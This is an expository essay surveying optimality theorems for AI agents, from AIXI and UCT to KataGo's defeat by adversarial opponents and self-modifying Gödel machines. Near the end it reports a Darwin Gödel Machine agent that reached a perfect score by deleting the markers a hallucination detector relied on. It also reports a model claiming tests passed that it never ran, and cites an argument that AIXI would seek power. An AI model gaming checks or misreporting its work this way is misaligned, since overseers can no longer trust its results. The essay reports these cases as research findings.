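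*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an agent called Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, provided that it looks ahead only a bounded distance. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Leike and Hutter had listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible in 2015, but the proof they relied on covers only agents that never choose at random, and Inq sometimes chooses at random.

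*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, a newer agent that explores in a simpler way. AIQI directly predicts the total future reward for each action, without predicting what its environment will do. It picks the action with the highest prediction, except on a small fraction of steps, when it picks at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's gap eventually stays below any chosen $\varepsilon$ if its settings are suitable for that $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct one about its own future rewards. This assumption is demanding because those rewards depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its predictions.

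### Why exploring agents fall into traps

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent's policy with the best policy available from its present situation. If the agent has fallen into a trap, even the best policy does no better from there, so the gap is zero.

Suppose AIQI must choose between waiting and acting, and picks at random on 1% of steps. It then acts on at least 0.5% of steps, and the chance that it has never acted after 1,000 steps is below 1%. In the world where acting brings 0 forever, it has almost certainly lost all future reward by then. From that point on it is optimal by this definition, because no action can bring a reward. Thompson sampling has the same problem. By the agent's own initial beliefs, its long-run reward will average 0.1, half of what it would get by waiting.

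Cohen and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any asymptotically optimal agent, as long as the real environment does not offer nearly maximal rewards forever. They first show that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it jumped off a roof three times and then never again, although it had endless opportunities. Some computable environment is identical to the real one until the fourth jump and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart without jumping again, and if it never does, it is far from optimal in the second one. So it must jump a fourth time, and the same argument applies to every later jump.

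If each attempt at something has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, and the chance of surviving endless attempts is zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses the ability to make such attempts, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. They prove a similar result for weak asymptotic optimality.

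The theorem gives no timescale, so an agent might operate safely for a very long time before the outcome it describes. It also assumes the agent must do well in every computable environment, however far-fetched. An engineer who is sure that jumping off a roof never leads to paradise can exclude environments where it does, but must then justify excluding them. Cohen and colleagues think AIXI may be behaving reasonably when it decides further exploration is not worth the risk.

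They propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, such as a human pilot, choose the action. In the long run, its reward at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, and it protects the agent from reckless exploration only if the mentor avoids disaster.

### Every policy maximises something

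AIXI's rewards are at least fixed in advance. As with the delivery agent, "it maximises expected utility" excludes no behaviour if the utility function can be anything. To fit any policy $\pi$ step by step, let

$$U_\pi=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\,[a_t=\pi(h_{<t})],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes at step $t$ and 0 if it does not. An agent that follows $\pi$ gets the highest possible utility, 1, in every environment and whatever it believes. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses an example from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, a creature that does nothing but twitch. It maximises a function that rewards exactly those twitches.

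The claim can rule out behaviour when the utility function is restricted. Suppose a person prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one they prefer. Starting with an apple, they can swap it for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, and end up with the same fruit and three cents less. No utility function that depends only on the fruit and the money, and increases with money, fits these choices. A function of the whole history can fit them, because it can assign utility to the swaps themselves.

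A theorem about maximising utility cannot show by itself that an AI system will pursue goals in the world. Showing this also requires evidence about what the system values, for example that its developers trained it to bring about certain results. AI Impacts argues that there is still a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

AIXI's best policy depends on its prior as well as its utility function. Leike and Hutter prove that if AIXI's utility depends on only a limited number of steps, then for every policy there is a prior that makes it the only optimal one. Under another prior, all policies are equally good, because each program in the language that defines the prior begins with a random string that scrambles the agent's actions.

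*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to other utility functions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that events in the far future change its value only slightly. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose that pressing a button at step $n$ has utility $1-1/n$ and never pressing it has utility 0. Waiting one more step before pressing is always better, but an agent that always waits gets 0. The condition still allows empty utility functions such as $U_\pi$, which is continuous.

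Wyeth and Hutter also found that the original definition makes an implicit choice about how to interpret programs in AIXI's mixture that stop producing percepts. Nobody can filter out all such programs. If the silence means that the agent has died, it gets no further reward. In one of their examples, a safe action brings a reward of 1 each time, while a risky one brings 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. But if the silence only means that a hypothesis has run out of predictions, one can ignore it and rescale the remaining probabilities, which makes always choosing the risky action worth 2. Which action AIXI treats as best therefore depends on the interpretation.

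### What AIXI is for

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, use AIXI as an upper limit on machine intelligence. Like AIXI's other defenders, they do not present it as a design for a safe or practical machine. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately tell engineers how to build a modern engine. Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may serve as a "gold standard", despite their negative results.

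The comparison with thermodynamics is only partly convincing. Any engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, whereas AIXI's limit depends on the language that defines the prior. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language may matter in practice, though they add that many researchers consider it irrelevant in the long run because an interpreter between languages has a fixed length. That argument works for prediction, but the dogmatic prior shows that it fails for action. As a remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest training an approximate version on as much data from interesting sources as possible. The data would then largely replace the prior, and the guarantee would depend on how well they represent the world in which the agent acts.

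A precise definition also helps show how an ideal agent would fail. The results about dogmatic priors and traps could be proved because AIXI and asymptotic optimality have exact definitions. Wyeth and Hutter are interested in other utility functions partly because of an argument they cite that, whatever rewards its creators gave it, AIXI would seek power even at their expense.

Every real agent is part of the world it acts in, but AIXI treats itself as standing outside the world. The environments it considers are all computable, or nearly so, while AIXI is not, so none of them can contain AIXI itself or another AIXI for it to reason about. According to Genewein and colleagues, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses this with a larger class of environments that can include other universal agents. They also list alternatives to AIXI, including Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine,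 a program that can rewrite its own code.

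## Go programs and the theorem that search finds the best move

Nobody can run AIXI, but some practical programs also have a theorem about choosing the best action. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. Go programs choose their moves by tree search, exploring possible continuations of the game. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári presented a search method called UCT and proved that it almost certainly finds the best move if it runs for long enough. Later programs that search in a similar way became far stronger than any human. One of the strongest, KataGo, then lost 97% of its games against an opponent that amateurs can beat.

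### How UCT chooses what to explore

A game can be represented as a tree. The root is the current position, each branch is a legal move to a new position, and the branches end where the game ends. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so no program can examine the whole tree.

UCT treats the choice at each position like a choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler should mostly play the machine that has paid best so far, but should sometimes try the others in case their poor results were bad luck. UCT simulates many games from the current position. At every position in a simulated game, it plays the move $a$ with the highest score

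$$\bar X_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_a}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, $n_a$ is the number that continued with move $a$, and $\bar X_a$ is the average result of those simulations for the player whose turn it is. The second term is a bonus for moves that UCT has rarely tried. After each simulated game, UCT updates the counts and averages along the path it took. When time runs out, it plays the move with the highest average at the root.

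Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has an average of 0.6 after 80 simulations, and move B has an average of 0.5 after 20. Their scores are

$$0.6+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 100}{80}}\approx 0.94,\qquad 0.5+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 100}{20}}\approx 1.18,$$

so UCT tries B next, although A has done better so far. If B's average stays at 0.5, its bonus shrinks with each attempt, and UCT returns to A after 29 more simulations.

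### The convergence theorem

The theorem in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* covers decision problems with a maximum length, a limited number of actions at each step and bounded rewards. For such problems, the bonus needs a larger constant if the tree is deeper. Let $\hat a_n$ be the move that UCT would choose at the root after $n$ simulations, and let $a^*$ be the best move. Then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P(\hat a_n\neq a^*)=0.$$

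The argument starts at the end of the game and works backwards. In a position one move from the end, the logarithm in the bonus grows without limit, so UCT keeps trying every move. But the logarithm grows so slowly that the worse moves get a shrinking share of the simulations, and the position's average result approaches the result of its best move. Once it is close, the same reasoning shows that the averages one move earlier also become nearly right, and so on back to the root.

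Kocsis and Szepesvári left out most of their proofs for lack of space. Other researchers later found a gap in the part about how fast the averages settle when results are random. For a game without chance, the backwards argument is enough to prove the limit.

In early experiments on random game trees with two possible moves at each position, the number of simulations UCT needed to find the best move roughly doubled for every two moves added to the game's length. This was about as good as alpha-beta search, a standard exact method.

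### A tree on which UCT takes almost forever

A year later, *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) described a simple puzzle on which UCT does extremely badly. At each of $D$ positions in a chain, a single player can stop or continue. If $D$ is 20, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping after one step gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last position. The best plan is to continue every time, which gives 1, but until UCT has reached the end, it gets higher rewards the earlier it stops.

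Let $N_d$ be the number of simulations that have reached the position $d$ steps along the chain. Before UCT finds the end, the average for continuing is always at least $1/D$ below the payoff for stopping. It continues only if the bonus makes up the difference, which requires

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_{d-1}}{N_d}}\ge\frac1D,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N_{d-1}\ge e^{N_d/(2D^2)}.$$

The bonus can favour continuing only if UCT has stopped at least as often as it has continued. So when UCT is about to reach the end for the first time, each position must have at least twice as many simulations as the next. With $D$ = 20, the position six steps along has at least $2^{13}$ = 8,192. The inequality then gives at least 28,000 simulations for the position five steps along and about $1.6\times10^{15}$ for the one four steps along. For the position three steps along, the number has more than 800 billion digits,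 and getting from there to the root takes three more exponentials.

The required number of simulations is thus a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the depth of the tree. An exhaustive search of a tree with two choices at each of 20 steps would check only $2^{20}$ endings, about a million.

Coquelin and Munos explain that UCT is too optimistic about the results it already has. The bonus is meant to raise each move's score above its true value until UCT has enough evidence. This works for slot machines with fixed odds, but the average for continuing depends on the moves UCT itself chooses later in the chain. The score for continuing can therefore stay below its true value for an extremely long time. The theorem still holds on this tree because UCT eventually reaches the end.

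### What AlphaZero-style programs do differently

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. A neural network looks at each position and produces a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses the estimate instead of playing every simulated game to the end. At each position it picks the move with the highest

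$$\bar V_a+c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n_a},$$

where $\bar V_a$ is the average estimate after move $a$, $P_a$ is the network's probability for it, and $c$ is a constant. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) describes these learned probabilities as one of the main differences from UCT. The final choice usually depends on how many simulations each move received, not on its average. During training, the network learns to predict the outcome of its own searches and the winners of its games.

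UCT must try every move before it can compare them, while the network lets a program concentrate on a few plausible moves out of hundreds. This saves a lot of computation when the network is right. But suppose the network gives the only winning move a probability of 0.001, and the search scores untried moves as if their average were 0. If $c$ is 2 and the favourite move has an average of 0.9, the search first tries the winning move after about 200,000 simulations.

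The 2006 theorem does not cover this rule. A similar limit argument works if the network gives every legal move some probability and the search eventually reaches finished games, but the search can still be extremely slow in the worst case. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired an oversight in the 2007 proofs and extended them to AlphaZero's rule. They assume that the network gives both choices in the puzzle a probability of one half. For 20 steps and $c$ = 4, their inequalities imply that the search needs more than $10^{100}$ simulations to find the end. The paper gives a figure of $10^{200}$, which is more than its formula supports. The search would find the end much sooner with a network that favoured continuing, so its speed depends on what the network has learned.

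Search with very few simulations can even make the choice worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves. Their true values are 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A program that picked a move at random with these probabilities would get 0.2 on average. A program that uses its only two simulations on the two most probable moves finds that both are worth 0, picks one of them and gets 0.

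AlphaZero can fail in the same way when it does not try every move at the root, although Danihelka and colleagues report that it works well with many simulations. Their alternative selects the moves to examine partly at random and provably does at least as well on average as following the network alone. This guarantee holds for any number of simulations, but it assumes that the program evaluates the moves it examines correctly.

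Some games are small enough for a computer to solve exactly, so researchers can compare a program's moves with perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) did this for Connect Four and Chomp. AlphaZero learned to play both games well but did not routinely match perfect play. Adding a stronger learning signal brought it much closer, especially in Chomp. Go is too large to solve this way, so its programs' ratings come from games against people and other programs.

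### An opponent that beats KataGo

By that measure, KataGo is extremely strong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that the version they studied played like a weak professional without search and surpassed every human at somewhat more than 128 simulations per move. With 512, its estimated rating was over 600 points above the best human player's, so it should win about 97% of games against that player.

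People still need help to win ordinary games against KataGo. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it 2–1 in a match in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But he started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*).

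Wang and colleagues set out to find an opponent that beats KataGo without being good at Go. They trained a second, smaller network by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. It could obtain the KataGo network's evaluation of any position, but not the network's weights. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The resulting opponent exploits KataGo's misjudgement of certain circular groups of stones. In a typical loss, KataGo rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the group. The opponent loses to human amateurs, who do not make this mistake.

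Extra search made KataGo lose less often, but it still lost most games. The opponent won all 1,000 games when KataGo used no search and 97.3% of 1,000 when it used 4,096 simulations per move. The opponent's win rate fell to 82% at a million simulations per move and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rates could easily differ by ten percentage points. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

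Wang and colleagues also examined ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations per move, each its last chance to win. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of them with 5,000 simulations and in seven with 250,000. These games were against an early version of the opponent. When the fully trained version beat KataGo at ten million simulations, the decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before KataGo lost the group, instead of 6.4. The opponent had apparently learned, by training against deeper search, to steer towards mistakes that take more search to detect.

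Some weaknesses do disappear with search. An earlier opponent, trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It could no longer win once KataGo used 32 simulations per move.

People can exploit the circular groups too. One member of the team, an expert amateur, studied the opponent's games and then won 14 out of 15 against the strongest program available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. Without a computer's help, he also beat KataGo when it ran 100,000 simulations per move. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to repeat.

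### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such groups as the starting point for a small fraction of its training games. Later versions hardly ever lost to the original opponent. But when Wang and colleagues trained that opponent further against a new version, the opponent won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network that Go programs normally use with a vision transformer, to find out whether convolutional networks, which process an image or board in small patches, were the cause of the problem.

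| Program | Win rate of an opponent trained against it, at 4,096 simulations | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on circular groups | 47% | 18% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
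| New program with a vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 |

Each row has a different opponent with a different amount of training, so the rise between 2023 and 2024 does not mean that the extra training made KataGo worse. The opponents in the table all exploited circular groups, though the details varied. Tseng and colleagues also found an opponent that beat the December 2023 version in another way, but that opponent did much worse when KataGo searched more.

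The defences did have some effect. After the nine rounds, one newly trained opponent won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Defending against any single opponent also took relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. But KataGo learned to handle the groups it had seen without learning the general idea, which human beginners pick up easily. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake.

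### The limit and the budget

None of these defeats contradicts the convergence theorem. KataGo does not use UCT's rule, and even for UCT the theorem only ensures that some number of simulations is enough for a given position and error tolerance. The theorem allows that number to be far above ten million. With unlimited search KataGo would presumably stop making the mistake, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but it has to move after a limited number of simulations.

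Theorems about self-play have the same limitation. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's version had evidently not reached such a strategy after about 57 million games.

KataGo's rating reflected the positions that come up in ordinary games, so it was not evidence of safety in every position either. If ordinary opponents rarely create a dangerous circular group, losses from it hardly affect the rating, but an opponent that aims for these groups can produce one in almost every game. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did.

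A theorem for a fixed number of simulations would be more useful. Coquelin and Munos proved one for a modified version of UCT that explores more near the root, but for a game of 200 moves with only two choices each time, their bound guarantees nothing until the program has run more than $10^{150}$ simulations. The guarantee from Danihelka and colleagues applies even to a small number of simulations, but it requires correct evaluations, and KataGo's evaluations of the circular groups were badly wrong.

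## The Gödel machine, which changes itself only after a proof

KataGo's network changed during training, but people had fixed the rules by which it searched and learned. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that can also rewrite such rules. It can change any part of its code, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after it proves that the change will increase its expected utility. Schmidhuber proved that every such change is "globally optimal". The machine remains a theoretical design, and it might never find a useful proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025, tests its changes on programming tasks instead of proving that they help. It became much better at those tasks, but in one experiment it reached a perfect score by disabling the check.

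### The parts of the machine

The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a piece of code, called a switchprog, and a proof that running it would be worthwhile. A switchprog may overwrite both programs.

Programmers have to supply the axioms for these proofs. Some axioms describe the hardware, including how each instruction changes the contents of memory. Others give the machine's initial code, which is possible because a program can contain a full description of itself, just as some programs print their own source code. The remaining axioms cover arithmetic, probability, the environment and the utility function. The utility $u$ is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, as for AIXI. The axioms need not describe the environment completely and may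 specify only a set of possible environments that it belongs to.

Before the machine runs a switchprog, it must prove a target theorem of the form

$$u(\text{switch at step } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at step } t_1).$$

The step $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking takes time. If the machine does not switch, its current code keeps running and searching for other switchprogs.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine begins with a time-limited version of AIXI that needs an enormous set-up phase before its first action. According to the axioms, pressing a lever repeatedly earns the highest reward. The machine can easily find a short proof that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing.

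### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's theorem seems to rule out the possibility that the machine misses a better improvement by accepting the first one it finds. It states that if the axioms are consistent, running the switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another. The proof takes only a few lines. The utility of not switching already accounts for everything the machine might find later, so proving the target theorem means proving that switching now is better than continuing to search.

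But the comparison covers only what the current searcher would find, and when. Suppose a machine runs for 1,000 steps and earns a reward of 1 per step. At step 100 it finds a switchprog that would earn 2 per step, for a total of 900 × 2 = 1,800. Another switchprog would earn 10 per step, but the searcher would not find it, or anything else useful, until step 990. Waiting for it would earn 890 × 1 + 10 × 10 = 990. Switching now is therefore "globally optimal", although a program that earns five times as much per step exists.

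The machine must also prove that waiting is worth less than switching now. If the searcher were going to find the better program at step 110, waiting would be worth 10 × 1 + 890 × 10 = 8,910. So the machine must prove an upper limit on what its search could still achieve, without carrying out that search.

Consistent axioms are not enough to ensure that the conclusion holds in the real world. An axiom that a lever brings a reward can be consistent even if someone has disconnected the lever. The machine would then prove that it should press the lever, and would get nothing. The guarantee also depends on the utility function, which the machine can replace only if the new function is an improvement by the old function's measure.

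The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find a proof. The searcher runs many proof-generating programs in turn and gives more time to those with higher starting probabilities. If the programming language has 32 instructions, a program of 20 instructions may start with a probability of $32^{-20} = 2^{-100}$. The searcher may then spend about $2^{100}$ steps on other programs before it runs the first step of this one. Schmidhuber proves that the search has the best possible order of complexity, but that result ignores constant factors, including this $2^{100}$. The machine could rewrite its searcher to remove the delay, but only after finding a proof.

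Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. He thinks this should not worry anyone, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". This is hard to accept, since programmers constantly improve software using tests rather than proofs.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

If the machine may rewrite any part of itself, a later change could undo the benefits of an earlier one. Schmidhuber answers that the proof justifying each change must take all later changes into account. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical obstacle to such proofs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

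Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and may open one only after proving, in a formal theory $T$, that this will not flood the valley. It must now decide whether to replace itself with a faster version that uses the same rule and theory. It cannot predict which gates the new version will open, because that would mean doing all the new version's computation in advance. It has to argue in general that the new version opens a gate only if $T$ proves that this is safe, and that whatever $T$ proves is true, so the valley will not flood.

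A person who trusts $T$ would accept this argument. But the program can accept only what it proves in $T$, and $T$ cannot prove that its own theorems about flooding are true. Write $\Box p$ for "there is a proof of $p$ in $T$" and $T\vdash p$ for "$T$ proves $p$". Löb's theorem, from 1955, states:

$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box p\to p),\ \text{then } T\vdash p.$$

So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves that opening this gate is safe, then opening it is safe" only if $T$ can already prove that opening the gate is safe. To approve its successor by this argument, the program would need a proof that every gate is safe to open.

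Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box p\to p$, and add "not $p$" to $T$ as an axiom. The extended theory then proves that $T$ has no proof of $p$. This is equivalent to saying that adding "not $p$" to $T$ causes no contradiction, so the extended theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result it must be inconsistent, so $T$ proves $p$. Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the difficulty, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for bounded proofs.

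In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) connect the obstacle to the Gödel machine. They study an agent that takes a suggested action only if it can prove that the action is at least as good as a default. If the default is to keep using the same procedure, the agent is essentially a Gödel machine, and target theorems become very difficult to prove. This casts doubt on one of Schmidhuber's examples of an easy proof, in which the machine doubles the speed of part of its proof searcher. A faster search is useful only if the changes it leads to are good, and the machine has trouble proving that in general. The lever example avoids the problem if the new program just presses the lever and never relies on another proof.

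Adding an axiom that $T$ is trustworthy makes the theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show how this could go wrong with an agent whose only goal is for somebody to press a button at some point. The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later, so waiting seems fine. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so it never presses the button. An agent using standard set theory cannot make this argument, and presses the button at once.

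### Ways around the obstacle

One remedy uses a series of theories, each made up of the theory below it plus an axiom that the lower theory's theorems are true. An agent using the theory at level 7 can approve a successor that uses level 6, which can approve one that uses level 5. After seven rewrites, the agent is using the lowest theory and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

Fallenstein and Soares consider a more promising, infinite series of theories. Each theory proves that the next is right about a limited class of statements, those saying that some condition a computer can check holds at every step. "The AI never destroys the world" can have this form if the environment is computable, but "Somebody will eventually press the button" does not. The agent can justify any number of rewrites, but only by arguments about statements of this kind. Target theorems about rewards can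 take this form if later rewards count for less and all the quantities involved are computable.

Another option, suggested in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), is to restrict the successor to proving theorems and not let it act, for example by limiting which parts of the code the machine may rewrite. This gives up the Gödel machine's main attraction, which is that it can rewrite any part of its own code.

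Another approach is to weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. A logic of knowledge, for instance, normally assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, and Löb's theorem then makes every statement provable. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this. Any such logic must drop at least one of the usual rules used to derive Löb's theorem.

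Probabilities may help, because an agent could decide that its successor is probably right without proving it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that certain expected-utility maximisers have no reason to modify themselves. The proofs assume that the environment rewards what an agent does and not how it thinks. For the more realistic agent, which makes one decision at a time, they also assume that if another plan is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that plan looks at least as good when considered separately.

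The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose an agent must choose a red or green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice in between. It gets \$10 for choosing green both times, \$5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, red looks better each time, although always choosing green pays twice as much. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones. Using probabilities does not automatically prevent procrastination either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, by Paul Christiano and others, had almost the same problem.

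### Testing changes instead of proving them

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the requirement of proof. The system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite only this program, such as its tools and the order in which it works, and the language model never changes.

The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks one, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new version on 10 tasks, and promising versions on up to 200. A version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This turned out to be useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse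 than their parents.

The main experiments lasted 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a set of tasks in existing Python projects, one run took about two weeks. The other benchmark, Polyglot, covers several programming languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the language model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
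| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The gain on SWE-bench is far too large to be luck, and most of the improvements also helped with other models or tasks. The improvements included a tool for replacing part of a file's text without rewriting the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a language model choose the best. But some of the measured gain came from selection. The winner scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to compare agents, but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

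Self-modification contributed to the result. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest version instead of an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. But the system could not alter the rules for managing the archive and choosing parents, so it could change less of itself than Schmidhuber's machine could.

### A perfect score without doing the task

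Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to fix a fault in the language model. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result without running the command. In one case, it wrote that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them.

To measure this, the researchers had the program insert special markers whenever it used a tool. If the model's own text contained these markers, it was imitating a tool's output. Each agent's score was its average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2. After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as removing invented results from the text. Another scored 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model still invented results, but the detector missed them because it relied on the markers.

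The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents. They found that this kind of cheating happened more often when the agents could see the code.

A proof requirement would not have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's utility function were the same score, and its axioms described the detector, it could prove that deleting the markers would increase its utility. The proof would be valid, and the change might well be globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense.

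### Accepting too much or too little

Later self-improving systems score higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench, and 93.3% on Polyglot. These systems used different language models, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from better self-improvement. The methods have also changed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the success of its descendants, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has agents learn from several agents' attempts at the same task. None of these systems proves that its changes are improvements.

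Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that any automatic method for approving changes, here called a gate, must sometimes err if it always gives an answer. As in the proof about the halting problem, a proposed replacement can run the gate on itself and then behave so that it is an improvement only if the gate rejects it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's theorem. They extend the result to a gate that only has to find one improvement among many proposals, and to gates that use randomness and may be wrong up to a third of the time.

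A gate that decides which self-changes to accept can still avoid one kind of error by making more of the other. A Gödel machine with true axioms accepts no change that lowers its expected utility, but it misses every improvement it cannot prove, which may be nearly all of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine finds many improvements but can also reward harmful changes.

Both guarantees hold again if "improvement" means a higher score on a test of limited length and there are finitely many proposals, because the gate can try every one. But the score may then rise while the agent gets worse. For example, if the test covers only an agent's first hour of work, updates that each gain one point in that hour but lose two afterwards will all pass. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the score rises and the agent gets worse at every step.

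*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that requires strong statistical evidence of improvement, rather than a proof, before it accepts a change. The system also limits the risk of error over the whole series of changes. One way to do this is to allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first change, 1.25% for the next and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. This protects against lucky test results but not against a bad test, so the agent that deleted the markers would probably have passed.

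*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators change too, because agents can learn to exploit a fixed one. A new evaluator must first pass a test against correct answers that do not depend on any evaluator. The method therefore relies on having such answers, which are easier to obtain for a programming exercise than for a question about long-term harm.

### What better theorem provers could change

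In 2003, the search for proofs was an obvious reason to doubt that a Gödel machine could work. AI systems can now write proofs about real software, as Claude did for 123 libraries, so some self-changes may be provable after all. The best candidates are changes that make code faster without altering its results. If $f$ is the old routine and $g$ the new one, the theorem to prove is

$$\text{for every input } x,\quad g(x)=f(x)\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{steps}(g,x)\le \mathrm{steps}(f,x).$$

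This requires no axioms about the outside world. If a fixed checker outside the rewritable code examines every change, no version has to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem is therefore not an obstacle, though the people who install the checker must trust it.

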